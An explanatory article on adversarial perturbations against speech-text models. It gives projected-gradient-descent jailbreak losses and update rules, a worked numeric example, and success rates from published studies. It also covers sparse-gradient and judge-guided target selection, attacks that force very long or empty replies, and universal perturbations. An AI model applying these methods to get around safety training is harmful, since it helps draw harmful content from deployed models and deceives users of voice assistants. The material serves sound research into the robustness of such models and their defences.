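# Adversarial perturbations against speech-text models: white-box attacks, transfer attacks and defences

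## What do speech-text models take in, and what is an adversarial perturbation?

A speech-text model is a language model that accepts recorded sound and written text in one input and replies in text, speech or both. People use these models to transcribe meetings, ask questions about a recording and hold spoken conversations, and some commercial voice agents built on them can also search the web or send email. Researchers also call these models speech language models (SLMs), speech LLMs, audio LLMs or large audio-language models (LALMs).

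An adversarial perturbation is a small signal that an attacker computes and adds to a recording to change a model's output. The recording may sound much the same to a listener, but the model may comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, abandon the task in its written instructions, or return nothing.

### From waveform to reply

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples. Each sample gives the air pressure at the microphone at one instant, usually on a scale from −1 to 1. Most speech models work with 16,000 samples per second, so a five-second spoken question is a list of 80,000 numbers. An attacker who controls the file can change any of them.

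The language model receives this list only after an audio encoder and an adapter have processed it. *TS-OPD* (September 2026), a paper on training such models, still describes this arrangement as "widely adopted". *Voxtral* (2025), the technical report on two openly released models from the French company Mistral AI, gives figures for every stage.

Software first converts the waveform into a log-mel spectrogram. It cuts the sound into short overlapping windows, measures each window's energy in a set of frequency bands, and takes the logarithm. The bands follow the mel scale, so they are narrower at low pitches than at high ones, roughly like human hearing. Voxtral uses 128 bands and starts a new window every 160 samples, or 10 milliseconds. It takes these conventions and its encoder from Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet (Radford,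 Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). The original version of Whisper used 80 bands.

The encoder is a neural network that turns the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors, each representing a moment of sound in its context. Voxtral's encoder produces 50 vectors per second. The adapter, a much smaller network, then merges every four vectors into one and converts the result to the format the language model uses for word vectors. A 30-second recording shrinks from 480,000 samples to 3,000 spectrogram columns, then to 1,500 encoder vectors and finally to 375 vectors, each covering 80 milliseconds. Mistral's researchers also tried faster and slower rates. They chose 12.5 vectors per second because the next slower rate hurt French transcription, and they suspect that at this rate each vector holds about as much information as a piece of written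 text.

The written prompt takes a shorter route. A tokeniser splits it into words and word fragments (tokens), and a table supplies one vector for each. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, a survey of the field, write the whole process in a form that simplifies to

next token = LM( Adapter(Encoder(x)), Embed(p) )

where x is the waveform and p the prompt. The model places the two sets of vectors end to end, produces one token of the reply, appends it to the text, and repeats. From the point where they join, recording and instruction are vectors of the same kind in a single sequence. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, see a particular weakness here, since audio can serve both as material to analyse and as an instruction to follow.

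Speech-text models differ in their encoders and adapters. Qwen2-Audio, an Alibaba model that researchers often attack, joins a Whisper encoder to a Qwen language model, and each of its audio vectors covers 40 milliseconds, according to *It Hears, It Sees too* (2025). IBM's Granite-Speech does not use Whisper. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025), which attacks both models, describes Granite-Speech's encoder as a stack of ten Conformer blocks, which combine attention over the whole recording with convolution over neighbouring moments, and its adapter as a network that condenses every 15 vectors into three. Whisper is still the usual choice of encoder. *Whisper-AuT* (2026) lists several well-known models that depend on it, and notes that Qwen3-Omni instead uses its own Whisper-like encoder, trained on 20 million hours of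 audio. Anyone can download Whisper, so an attacker often has a close copy of one component even when the rest of the model is secret.

### Cascades and discrete tokens

The older way to build a voice assistant is a cascade, in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript and an ordinary text model answers it. Arora and colleagues call the cascade a strong baseline with three drawbacks: it discards tone of voice and other information that words do not carry, its errors accumulate from stage to stage, and running several systems in series takes time. Unlike a speech-text model, however, a cascade lets a person or a filter check the transcript before the text model acts on it. This helps defenders, because a perturbation can affect the cascade's answer only by changing the transcript.

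It is less clear how much the two designs differ in practice. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared three speech-text models with cascades that paired Whisper with the same language models, so that only the route from sound to answer differed. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its cascade. When both misclassified a news story, they gave the same wrong label 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio differed more from its cascade. Under a babble of voices as loud as the speaker, the strongest cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points of accuracy on tasks that need only the words, while the speech-text models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of those tasks. This does not mean that cascades also resist attack, because Billa tested ordinary noise, and the cascades' robustness to noise comes from Whisper, which is easy to fool.

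Some speech-text models convert sound into discrete tokens. A quantiser replaces each encoder vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, and the language model treats the entry numbers as extra words in its vocabulary. These tokens may capture mainly the sounds of speech, or they may come from audio compression and also preserve the voice. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a hybrid model that takes in 25 continuous vectors and 25 discrete tokens per second of sound. The jumps between codebook entries make gradient-based attacks harder, but not impossible.

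### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Let x be the carrier, meaning the recording that the attacker starts from, and δ the perturbation. The model receives

x′ = x + δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that the attacker allows to any one sample. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models*, give the same definition for inputs of any type, requiring that the altered input stay within a fixed distance of the original and still change the output. Without a limit, the task would be trivial because an attacker could replace the whole recording.

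A budget caps the peak of the perturbation but gives no idea of how loud it is next to the speech. For that, researchers use the signal-to-perturbation ratio. Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024), in *SpeechGuard*, a study of jailbreaks by a team at Amazon, define it as

ratio in decibels = 10 · log₁₀( Σ xᵢ² / Σ δᵢ² ).

A higher ratio means a quieter perturbation. The perturbation's amplitude, as a fraction of the signal's, is 10^(−ratio/20). Each increase of 20 decibels divides this amplitude by ten, and each increase of 6 decibels roughly halves it.

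| Ratio | Amplitude of the perturbation, relative to the recording | Energy, relative to the recording |
|---|---|---|
| 60 dB | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000,000 |
| 40 dB | 1/100 | 1/10,000 |
| 35 dB | about 1/56 | about 1/3,200 |
| 24 dB | about 1/16 | about 1/250 |
| 10 dB | about 1/3 | 1/10 |
| 0 dB | equal | equal |

Many papers call the same quantity the signal-to-noise ratio, whether the added sound is random or computed. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) reports both the budget and the ratio for its attacks on Whisper: a budget of 0.005 came to 38 dB on average and a budget of 0.0015 to 49 dB. The conversion depends on the recording, because a perturbation of the same size is more conspicuous against a soft voice than a loud one. The ratio also doesn't measure audibility, because it averages over the whole recording. A hiss that speech would mask can stand out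 in a pause, and two perturbations with equal energy can differ greatly in how noticeable they are.

### Attacks on speech recognisers

Adversarial perturbations of speech are older than speech-text models. In Ma and colleagues' history, the first attacks on speech recognisers came around 2017 and were meant only to make the transcript wrong. By 2018 several groups could make a recogniser output a sentence of their choosing, such as a command to open a website, and some used models of human hearing to hide the perturbation beneath louder sounds. Universal perturbations, which work on many recordings without being recomputed for each one, appeared in 2019.

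Whisper's release in 2022 raised the question of whether a large quantity of training data would be enough to protect speech models from adversarial perturbations. Radford and colleagues had relied on diverse data to make Whisper robust, and it was robust to background noise. Olivier and Raj then attacked it with full access to the model, using projected gradient descent. This method alters the recording in many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the error, and keeps the total change within a set limit. They measured the result by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Extra words can push this rate above 100%.

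The largest Whisper model had a word error rate of 1.6% on clean recordings. White noise as loud as the speech raised it to 32.6%. A computed perturbation with about one fifty-sixth of the speech's amplitude, a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 dB, raised it to 45.3%. Larger models resisted such perturbations better than small ones, and the smallest multilingual model's word error rate reached 103%.

A conventional recogniser with 165 million parameters, trained on far less data than Whisper, had a word error rate of 89.1% under white noise, against 52.0% for the Whisper model closest to it in size. Under attack at 35 dB, the two were almost identical, at 75.9% and 75.4%. Whisper's training gave it considerable protection against random noise but essentially none against adversarial noise. Random noise spreads its energy over countless directions, most of them harmless, whereas an attack puts all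 its energy into the directions where the model is weakest.

Attacks designed to make the largest model output one exact sentence also worked, for 82.4% of recordings. This evidence is weaker because it comes from only 17 recordings, and the average ratio of 26.6 dB is hard to reconcile with the paper's rule that only attacks above 30 dB count as successes. A simpler attack caused the language-identification component to choose the wrong language. At 45 dB, it raised the word error rate of a mid-sized Whisper model above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, two languages with little training data. All of these attacks altered sound files directly, and none were played through a loudspeaker in a room.

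Speech-text models that reuse Whisper's encoder discard its decoder, the part that writes the transcript, so they don't necessarily inherit the weakness in the same form. However, they give an attacker much more to target than a transcript.

### What attackers want, and what they control

Published attacks on speech-text models pursue five main goals:

- A jailbreak draws out a reply that the model's safety training taught it to refuse. Peri and colleagues aimed only for an opening phrase of agreement, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue.
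- A chosen output is a particular sentence or action, such as a phishing link in the reply or a call to an outside tool.
- An overridden instruction leaves the model working, but on a task other than the one in the written prompt.
- Silence results when the model's first token is the one that marks the end of its output. Ma and colleagues point out that this could help banned speech slip past automated moderation.
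- A wrong transcript is the least demanding goal, since any error will do.

The attacker's position matters as much as the goal. In a jailbreak, the attacker is normally the user, who chooses both the recording and the text. A quiet perturbation then has limited value, because there may be no other listener to hide it from. Chen and colleagues study a third party who controls only the recording, such as a video that a user will ask an assistant to summarise. The victim is then an innocent user, who may be listening and whose instructions the attacker cannot know. The perturbation therefore has to work under many different instructions and escape notice, which makes the attack harder to build.

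Researchers also classify attacks by how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute how each sample affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has something in between, such as one component of the model or a closely related model. Attackers without full access usually compute a perturbation on one model, the surrogate, and try it unchanged on another, the victim. This is called a transfer attack.

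Ma and colleagues describe an adversary who cannot see inside the deployed model, yet they compute their attack with full access to its parameters. Both can be true if the deployed model is a copy of a public one. Chen and colleagues also assume full access, arguing that many providers publish their models or close variants. That assumption fails for a company that publishes neither.

### Safety training and how researchers count success

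A language model first learns from large amounts of general text. Developers then train it for safety by showing it harmful requests with suitable refusals, or by rewarding the replies they prefer, until it declines such requests by default. In speech-text models, the reward may ignore the sound. *Voxtral* describes preference training that aimed to improve response quality in general. To rank candidate replies, Mistral's researchers replaced the audio with its transcription and scored the result with a text-only model. Such a reward cannot distinguish between two recordings with the same transcript, however different their waveforms.

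The standard measure for jailbreaks is the attack success rate, the share of attacked requests that produce an unsafe reply. Another language model usually judges whether a reply is unsafe, and these judges make mistakes. Peri and colleagues count a reply only if it is both unsafe and relevant to the question, because a model that misinterprets the audio may produce an unsafe reply about another subject.

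The success rate also depends on which requests are counted. Peri and colleagues left out any question that the model already answered unsafely without an attack. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, counted every request, and found that ten open models gave unsafe replies to 7.1% of harmful requests read aloud by a synthetic voice with no attack. Their success rate therefore includes unsafe replies that the attack did not cause. They also report a benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a system turns down, because a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe. With no added defence, the ten models refused 17.1% of harmless requests on average.

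Attacks with other goals need other measures of success. For attacks that try to make the model output a chosen sentence, Olivier and Raj required an exact match. For attacks that try to make it output nothing, Ma and colleagues count the share of empty outputs, because word error rate can't reliably distinguish an empty transcript from nonsense. An empty transcript always scores exactly 100%, and a nonsensical one can get the same score.

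## How does projected gradient descent attack such a model?

An attacker who has a copy of a speech-text model can compute, for each sample of a recording, whether raising or lowering it would make a chosen reply more likely. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Olivier and Raj used against Whisper, adjusts the samples in many small steps and recomputes these directions at each step. With a speech-text model, the difficulty is choosing a target, since the reply can be any text.

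### Turning a jailbreak into a number

Attackers choose the words they want the model to produce, then use gradient descent to alter the sound so that those words become more probable. This works because the probability the model gives to a particular word changes smoothly with the sound. Attackers can't optimise directly for compliance, which is a judgement about the finished text, because a tiny change to the sound usually leaves that text unchanged and so provides no useful gradient. Peri and colleagues chose a phrase of agreement followed by a restatement of the spoken question as their target.

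Let r₁ … rₘ be the tokens of this target opening, p the written prompt, x the carrier and δ the perturbation. The attacker minimises the cross-entropy loss

L(δ) = −(1/m) · Σᵢ log P( rᵢ | x + δ, p, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁ ).

The loss L is zero if the model gives every target token a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall. The geometric mean of the probabilities is e^(−L), so a loss of 0.105 corresponds to a mean of 90% and a loss of 0.357 to 70%.

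The terms r₁ … rᵢ₋₁ on the right-hand side come from teacher forcing. To find the probability of the third target token, the attacker's software feeds the model the first two target tokens, even if the model would have started with an apology. One pass through the model then gives all m probabilities. Developers train language models with the same loss, but an attacker adjusts the data instead of the parameters. Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2026) note in *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* that the sum must skip audio positions, because only text positions have a target.

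After the attack, the model generates each token based on the ones it has already produced. If each of ten target tokens has a probability of 90% given the ones before it, a model that samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities will produce all ten only about 35% of the time. Many experiments instead use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, so any target token with a probability above 50% is certain to appear.

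### The step and the projection

Backpropagation carries the gradient of the loss through the language model, the adapter, the encoder and the spectrogram to the waveform. The resulting gradient, ∇L, has one entry per audio sample, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that sample rose. Gradients must be able to pass through the speech front-end, and some front-ends do not allow this.

The attacker then updates the perturbation:

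δ ← Π( δ − α · sign(∇L) ).

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every sample moves by the step size α. The projection Π resets any value above ε to ε and any value below −ε to −ε.

The gradient points towards higher loss, so an attacker who wants a target reply has to subtract it. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks and defences on two public models, gives the update with a plus sign, which would make the target reply less likely. A plus sign is correct when the attacker only wants a wrong transcript and so raises the loss on the correct one. The attack in *SPIRIT* often succeeded, which suggests that the error is in the printed formula and not in the software.

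Taking the sign discards information about which samples matter most. This makes sense when the budget limits each sample separately, because moving a sample with a small gradient still helps a little and doesn't reduce how far the others can move. Some attackers keep the gradient's proportions instead. *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models* (2026), which optimises the written prompt together with the audio, divides the gradient by its overall length, so samples with large gradients move furthest. Dingeto and colleagues replace the projection as well. They write δ = ε · tanh(u) and adjust u freely. Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the perturbation cannot exceed the budget, and they argue that gradients flow more smoothly than with a hard cut-off.

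Projected gradient descent does not work directly on written text because tokens are discrete and cannot be changed by small amounts. Attacks on text have to search through substitutions instead. Peri and colleagues cite this difference as a reason to expect models that accept audio or images to be easier to attack.

### A worked example

A constructed example shows why so many tiny changes can add up. Suppose that a model begins its reply with either a refusal or an agreement, and that the log-odds of agreement, log(P/(1 − P)), are a linear function of the perturbation:

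z = −3 + Σ wᵢδᵢ.

The five-second recording has 80,000 samples. Every weight wᵢ is either +0.05 or −0.05, and the perturbation budget is 0.001. With no perturbation the log-odds are −3, so the model agrees about 5% of the time.

The loss is −log P, and its gradient with respect to sample i is −(1 − P)·wᵢ. Subtracting the sign of the gradient therefore moves each sample in the direction of its weight, so all 80,000 changes raise the log-odds. With a step size of 0.0002, each step adds 80,000 × 0.05 × 0.0002 = 0.8 to the log-odds.

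| Steps taken | Change to each sample | Log-odds of agreement | Probability of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3.0 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.0002 | −2.2 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.0004 | −1.4 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.0006 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 4 | 0.0008 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 5 | 0.0010 | 1.0 | 73% |

A sixth step would take every sample to 0.0012, and the projection would bring it back to 0.001. The total shift is 4.0. With the plus sign from *SPIRIT*, the same five steps would take the log-odds to −7 and the probability of agreement below 0.1%.

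If each sample changes by the same 0.001 but with a random sign, the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The typical shift is √80,000 × 0.05 × 0.001, or about 0.014, which leaves the probability at 5%. The aligned perturbation is therefore 283 times as effective as the random one at equal loudness. To match it, random noise would need an amplitude of about 0.28, more than a quarter of full scale. The gap widens with the length of the recording, because the aligned shift grows in proportion to the number of samples and the random shift only with its square root.

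The weight of 0.05 is assumed for easy arithmetic. A real model is not linear, so the weights change as the recording changes, and the attacker has to recompute them at each step. The weights also differ greatly from one moment to the next. The example covers a single word, whereas an attack must raise the probability of a whole phrase, and it doesn't show whether a model that has agreed will go on to give a harmful answer. It also leaves out how the perturbation sounds.

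### The first white-box jailbreaks

When Peri and colleagues published *SpeechGuard* in 2024, they knew of no earlier study of jailbreaks against speech-language models. They attacked four models of their own, each of which joined a 300-million-parameter Conformer encoder to a public language model, either Flan-T5-XL (3 billion parameters) or Mistral-7B (7 billion). Neither language model had explicit safety training, so the team trained the combined models to refuse harmful requests. One of the two Flan-T5 models skipped preliminary transcription training, and one of the two Mistral models received extra safety training on text.

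The team started with 390 harmful questions and kept the 180 that two leading text models both declined to answer. Fifteen American English speakers read them aloud. Each question appears at two sampling rates, so the 360 recordings cover only 180 different questions. Claude 2.1, a language model from Anthropic, judged whether each reply was unsafe and relevant. Four of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand and chose the instructions for Claude that gave judgements closest to their labels. The agreement score, which counts both missed cases and false alarms, exceeded 80%. The researchers used the same 100 replies to choose the instructions and to measure agreement, so agreement on new replies may have been lower.

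| Model | Success of the attack | Average signal-to-perturbation ratio | Success of random noise at 30 dB | Success of random noise at 60 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, no transcription training | 93.4% | 62 dB | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Flan-T5 | 95.2% | 64 dB | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Mistral | 96.6% | 68 dB | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| Mistral, extra safety training | 97.0% | 68 dB | 7.3% | 5.0% |

At 62 to 68 dB, the perturbation's amplitude is between 1/1,260 and 1/2,500 of the speech's. Random noise at 30 dB is 40 to 80 times stronger, yet it succeeded less than 8% of the time. The extra safety training did nothing to stop the attack. Of the successful attacks, 80% took fewer than 20 steps on the Mistral models and up to 40 on the Flan-T5 models.

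Peri and colleagues include the projection in their formula but ran the experiments without it, because the attacks succeeded at such low volumes that a budget would have made no difference. Even without the projection, no sample could move by more than 0.001, the budget in the worked example, because each step moved a sample by at most 0.00001 and no attack ran for more than 100 steps. Changes this small are close to the limits of an ordinary 16-bit sound file, in which the smallest recordable difference is about 0.00003.

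The comparison with random noise slightly favours the attack. An attack stopped at the first reply that the judge called unsafe and relevant, so the judge had up to 100 chances to make a mistake in the attacker's favour, while random noise had three attempts per recording at each volume. This can't explain a gap of about 90 percentage points, but the exact rates are less reliable. Where Peri and colleagues test noise as a defence, they report undefended success rates of 90.3% to 93.9% for the same four models, about three or four points lower than in their main results, and their abstract gives an average of 90%. They didn't release the models, so nobody else can repeat the experiment exactly.

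### The same attack on public models

Djanibekov and colleagues attacked two models that anyone can download, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni. The latter also uses Whisper's encoder but passes its output to a Llama language model. They took 246 harmful requests in eight categories and used speech synthesisers to read them in three voices. Averaged over the voices, the attack succeeded in 79.5% of cases on Qwen2-Audio and 91.7% on LLaMA-Omni. On Qwen2-Audio, the average success rate varied somewhat by voice, from 76% for the male voice to 82% for one of the two female voices.

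Without an attack, neither Qwen2-Audio nor LLaMA-Omni complied with any spoken or written request. Random noise with peaks of about 0.1, twice the attack's limit of 0.05 per sample, did not change this. That limit was still 50 times the one in Peri and colleagues' experiments, and the attacks took far longer. Djanibekov and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 steps. Reaching 80% success took 600 to 800 steps on Qwen2-Audio and 400 to 700 on LLaMA-Omni.

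They counted any affirmative reply as a success, which is generous because the model sometimes began as the attacker wanted and then refused. The perturbations also made the speech harder to recognise. Whisper's word error rate on the attacked requests ranged from 6% to 17% across the categories, whereas random noise with twice the peak amplitude never raised it above 4%. Djanibekov and colleagues noticed that the sensitive words were distorted most and often became harmless words that sound similar. The model may therefore have misheard some requests as milder ones and agreed to those.

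A later experiment on Qwen2-Audio gives more reliable figures. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested AdvWave-P, an attack that adds a perturbation to the whole recording, with a budget of 0.01, on all 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. A language model judged 0.8% of the replies to be jailbreaks without the attack and 76.7% with it. One of the researchers then labelled 120 of the replies to attacked recordings without knowing which condition they came from. The judge missed 13 of the 99 replies that the researcher considered jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 21. Correcting for these errors raises the estimate to about 87%, with a plausible range of 83% to 95%. The correction depends on one person's labels, but it indicates that the judge did not inflate the result.

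The evidence for LLaMA-Omni is less clear. Djanibekov and colleagues found that it complied with none of their requests before the attack. In *Sparse Tokens Suffice*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 50 AdvBench requests to it in two synthetic voices. It refused 5% of the time, and a language model classified 49% of the replies as compliant. The teams used different requests, voices and tests of success, any of which could contribute to the difference. If the second result is closer to the truth, LLaMA-Omni had little safety training to defeat, and a high success rate on it is weak evidence of the attack's strength.

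Fang and colleagues also ran *SpeechGuard*'s attack on newer models. It prevented a refusal in 100% of cases on Qwen3-Omni and 94% on Qwen2.5-Omni, but the judge found real compliance in only 42% and 49%. On LLaMA-Omni, compliance was 34%, lower than with no attack at all. The attack can still prevent refusals on recent models, but it is much less reliable at producing harmful answers.

### Changing only part of the recording

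PGD normally alters every sample at every step. Fang and colleagues investigated whether it needs to. Each vector that the front-end produces before the encoder's attention layers depends on a known stretch of the waveform. For each stretch, they summed the gradient's squared entries to measure how strongly that stretch affects the loss.

On Qwen3-Omni, the gradient was concentrated in a few moments of each recording. A recording had 60 such vectors on average, and over a whole attack the top five accounted for 74% of the total. Fewer than ten (16%) accounted for 90%. In the worked example, this would mean that most of the weights are close to zero and a few are very large.

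At each step, token-aware gradient optimisation ranks the stretches of the recording, keeps the gradient in the top quarter and sets the rest to zero, then takes the step and clips the result as usual. On Qwen3-Omni, the judge found compliance in 86% of cases, against 87% when the same attack updated the whole recording. On LLaMA-Omni the figures were 72% and 71%. The restriction had a larger effect on Qwen2.5-Omni, where compliance fell from 65% to 53%, although a second test with 200 other requests gave 62.5% with and without the restriction. On Qwen3-Omni, the attack still succeeded 67% of the time with only a tenth of the stretches, and 38% with a twentieth.

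The result shows which parts of the gradient make the attack effective, but restricting the attack to them doesn't save computation. The software has to compute the full gradient before it can decide which parts to discard, and the restricted attack needed 26% more steps on Qwen3-Omni. The attack may also alter more than a quarter of the recording, because the selection can change from step to step. The average speech-to-perturbation ratio was 21 to 22 dB, which puts the perturbations at about a twelfth of the speech's amplitude, more than 100 times the relative amplitude in Peri and colleagues' experiments.

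It matters whether the attacker imposes the restriction before or after computing the perturbation. Fang and colleagues also computed an ordinary perturbation for the whole recording and then deleted everything outside the most important quarter. Compliance on Qwen3-Omni dropped to 1%. Chen, Kim and colleagues found something similar when they divided perturbations by frequency instead of time. Removing only the highest of eight frequency bands from a finished perturbation cut success on Qwen2-Audio from 76.7% to 5.4%, and keeping any one band alone left success near zero. In a small trial with 20 requests, they recomputed the attack from the start using only about half of the frequency components, chosen at random, and success averaged 86%. Confining the recomputed attack to one or two selected bands gave between 0% and 40%. The parts of a finished perturbation evidently depend on one another,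 but an attacker who knows in advance which parts are available can often find a different perturbation that works.

### Choosing a reply that suits the model

On Qwen3-Omni, Fang and colleagues' attack achieved 87% compliance and *SpeechGuard*'s achieved 42%. Both figures come from updating the whole recording, so restricting the updates can't explain the difference. Two other changes probably contribute.

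One change is to the target phrase. Models phrase their answers differently, so an opening that is natural for one may be improbable for another. Fang and colleagues asked each model a few harmless questions and turned the first sentences of its answers into a template where they could insert any request. The other change is an extra term in the loss that penalises the model for ending its output straight after the target phrase. Safety training tends to act mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, teaching the model to apologise and stop, so a model that an attack has pushed into agreeing may still stop early.

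The attack also has to continue until the model assigns the target phrase a high probability. Fang and colleagues stopped each attack when the average probability per target token reached a set level. At 90%, Qwen3-Omni complied in 87% of cases, after an average of 257 steps. At 80%, compliance was 66%, and at 70% it was 32%. Even at the lowest level, 92% of replies did not open with a refusal. Checking for an affirmative opening is therefore a poor substitute for judging the whole reply, which is another reason to be cautious about the success rates in *SPIRIT*.

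Dingeto and colleagues go further and have the model generate the entire target reply. They wanted to hide the attack in a harmless carrier, a synthetic voice asking about the weather. This recording contains no harmful request for the model to agree to, so a phrase of agreement would not work as the target. The perturbation alone has to produce the whole harmful reply. AdvWave, an earlier attack, also searches for a suitable target reply, but Dingeto and colleagues find theirs by trial and error with a separate recording.

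In the first of the attack's two stages, the carrier is the harmful request itself. At every step the model produces six different replies, and another language model, the judge, scores each for harmfulness from 1 to 10. The attack then adjusts the sound to make replies with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, so no gradient needs to pass through the judge. If all the replies are refusals, the scores give the attack no reply to favour, and it targets an ordinary phrase of agreement until it makes progress again. The first stage ends when a reply scores at least 9. In the second stage, that reply becomes the fixed target for gradient descent on the weather question.

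The first stage found a suitable reply for 87% of 23 AdvBench requests, on average over five models, and for 67% of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, a more difficult collection. The models were two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, two sizes of Google's Gemma 3n, and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. The success of the complete attack depends heavily on the scorer:

| Scorer | AdvBench requests | JailbreakBench requests |
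|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, which requires a specific and convincing answer | 70.5% | 46.4% |
| LlamaGuard, which classifies text as safe or unsafe | 80.9% | 74.8% |
| JailbreakEval, here used with another text classifier | 75.6% | 59.0% |

The scorers' results differed widely for Phi-4-Multimodal. The first stage found a reply that met its standard for only 40% of the JailbreakBench requests, yet both classifiers counted the complete attack as a success for 73%. StrongREJECT's 34% fits the first stage's result better, so the classifiers were probably accepting replies of little use to an attacker.

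The perturbation was also loud. Dingeto and colleagues set the budget at 0.2, which is a fifth of the full scale and 200 times the budget in the worked example. Six listeners all confirmed that the attacked audio sounded like the question about the weather, but they had been told which sentence to listen for, and nobody asked them whether they heard anything odd. The attacked speech scored about 0.70 on a standard measure of intelligibility, which compares it with the original and gives 1 for a perfect match. These results support the claim that people can still understand the carrier, but not that they would fail to notice the perturbation. A larger budget brought no clear benefit. On the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni, the StrongREJECT rate was 87% at a budget of 0.2, 65% at 0.3 and 83% at 0.5. With 23 requests, a single reply changes the rate by more than four points, so these differences may be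 partly chance.

### Other goals need only another loss

The same update formula can be used for goals other than jailbreaks. In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used PGD to make speech-text models produce very long replies to ordinary questions, which ties up the provider's computers. This is the opposite of Ma and colleagues' silencing attack.

The length of a reply is a whole number, so it has the same defect as an objective as compliance does: small changes to the sound usually leave it unchanged. Cheng and colleagues replace it with an expected length. If pₜ is the probability that the model ends its output at step t, given that it has not already done so, the expected length is

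E = Σₜ t · pₜ · (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₜ₋₁),

which varies smoothly with the sound. Their loss combines this with three other terms. One directly lowers the score of the token that ends the output, with more weight on later steps, where an ending is more likely. Another raises the scores of the leading alternatives, and the last keeps the encoder's representation of the recording close to the original. They alter only the parts of the recording where someone is speaking, to make the perturbation harder to hear.

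The attack worked with a budget of 0.0001, a tenth of the budget in the worked example. On two recent open models, with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, 87% and 84% of the attacked recordings produced a reply that ran to the maximum length. Random noise had no such effect. The attack depends mostly on the term that suppresses the ending. Removing it reduced success from 84% to 12%, whereas removing any of the other three terms reduced it by at most five points. The researchers capped replies at 1,024 tokens to save computing time, so their experiments demonstrate replies more than four times the normal length, not endless ones.

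## Can one perturbation work on many recordings and requests?

A perturbation computed for one recording rarely works on another. Peri and colleagues took perturbations that had jailbroken their models on one spoken question and added them to a different question, trimming or repeating them to fit its length. These succeeded about as often as random noise, whose success rate stayed below 8% in the main experiments. Perturbations used on the recordings they were computed for succeeded more than 93% of the time on the same models.

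An attacker can do better by computing a single universal perturbation on many recordings. This suits an attacker who can't run hundreds of gradient steps for every new recording, or who has to prepare the signal before anyone speaks, as in a live call.

### One loss for many recordings

The change to the mathematics is small. Given J recordings x₁ … x_J, a written prompt p and a target reply r, the attacker minimises the average loss

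L(δ) = −(1/J) · Σⱼ log P( r | xⱼ + δ, p ).

Each step now follows the average of J gradients, one per recording. Where the gradients for a given audio sample have opposite signs, they cancel, so the perturbation keeps mainly the changes that help the attack on most recordings. To cover many requests or written prompts, the attacker averages over those too.

The worked example uses 80,000 samples and a budget of 0.001. Suppose it is extended to many recordings that share a common pattern of signs, and that each recording's weights match this pattern at a random 70% of samples. Any two recordings then agree at only 58% of samples (0.7² + 0.3²). A perturbation fitted to one of them moves 58% of the samples in the right direction for the other and 42% in the wrong direction, so most of its effect on the other cancels. With a hundred recordings, the average gradient acts as a majority vote at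 each sample and recovers almost the whole common pattern.

| Perturbation | Samples moved in the right direction | Shift in log-odds | Probability of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 5% |
| Fitted to this recording | 100% | 4.0 | 73% |
| Fitted to one other recording | 58% | 0.64 | 9% |
| Fitted to a hundred other recordings | 70% | 1.6 | 20% |

The universal perturbation would need 2.5 times the budget to reach 73%. The 70% figure is an assumption, and if the recordings had no pattern in common, averaging would not help on a new one. Peri and colleagues' test can't show whether real models have such a pattern, because fitting a perturbation to a single question does not favour a shared pattern.

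### Over the speech or before it

A perturbation added over speech meets different sounds in every recording. Ma and colleagues note that universal perturbations of this kind typically had to be precisely aligned with the recording, which is impractical for live audio. Many attackers therefore place a short segment, a, before the speech and leave the speech itself alone. If ⊕ stands for joining two recordings end to end, the model receives

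x′ = a ⊕ x.

If the perturbation is a separate segment placed before the speech, the front-end gets the same samples in the same place every time, with no speech mixed in. However, the attacker has to control the start of the recording, and a listener may notice an unmasked burst of noise before the voice. The signal-to-perturbation ratio is of little use for a segment that doesn't overlap the speech, so researchers usually give the segment's length and peak amplitude instead.

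### A sound that silences Whisper

Whisper ends its transcript when it produces a special end-of-text token. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) searched for a sound that would make this token come first, leaving the transcript empty. They optimised the sound to maximise the probability of this happening, multiplied across all training recordings. Taking logarithms turns this into the average loss above, with a one-token target.

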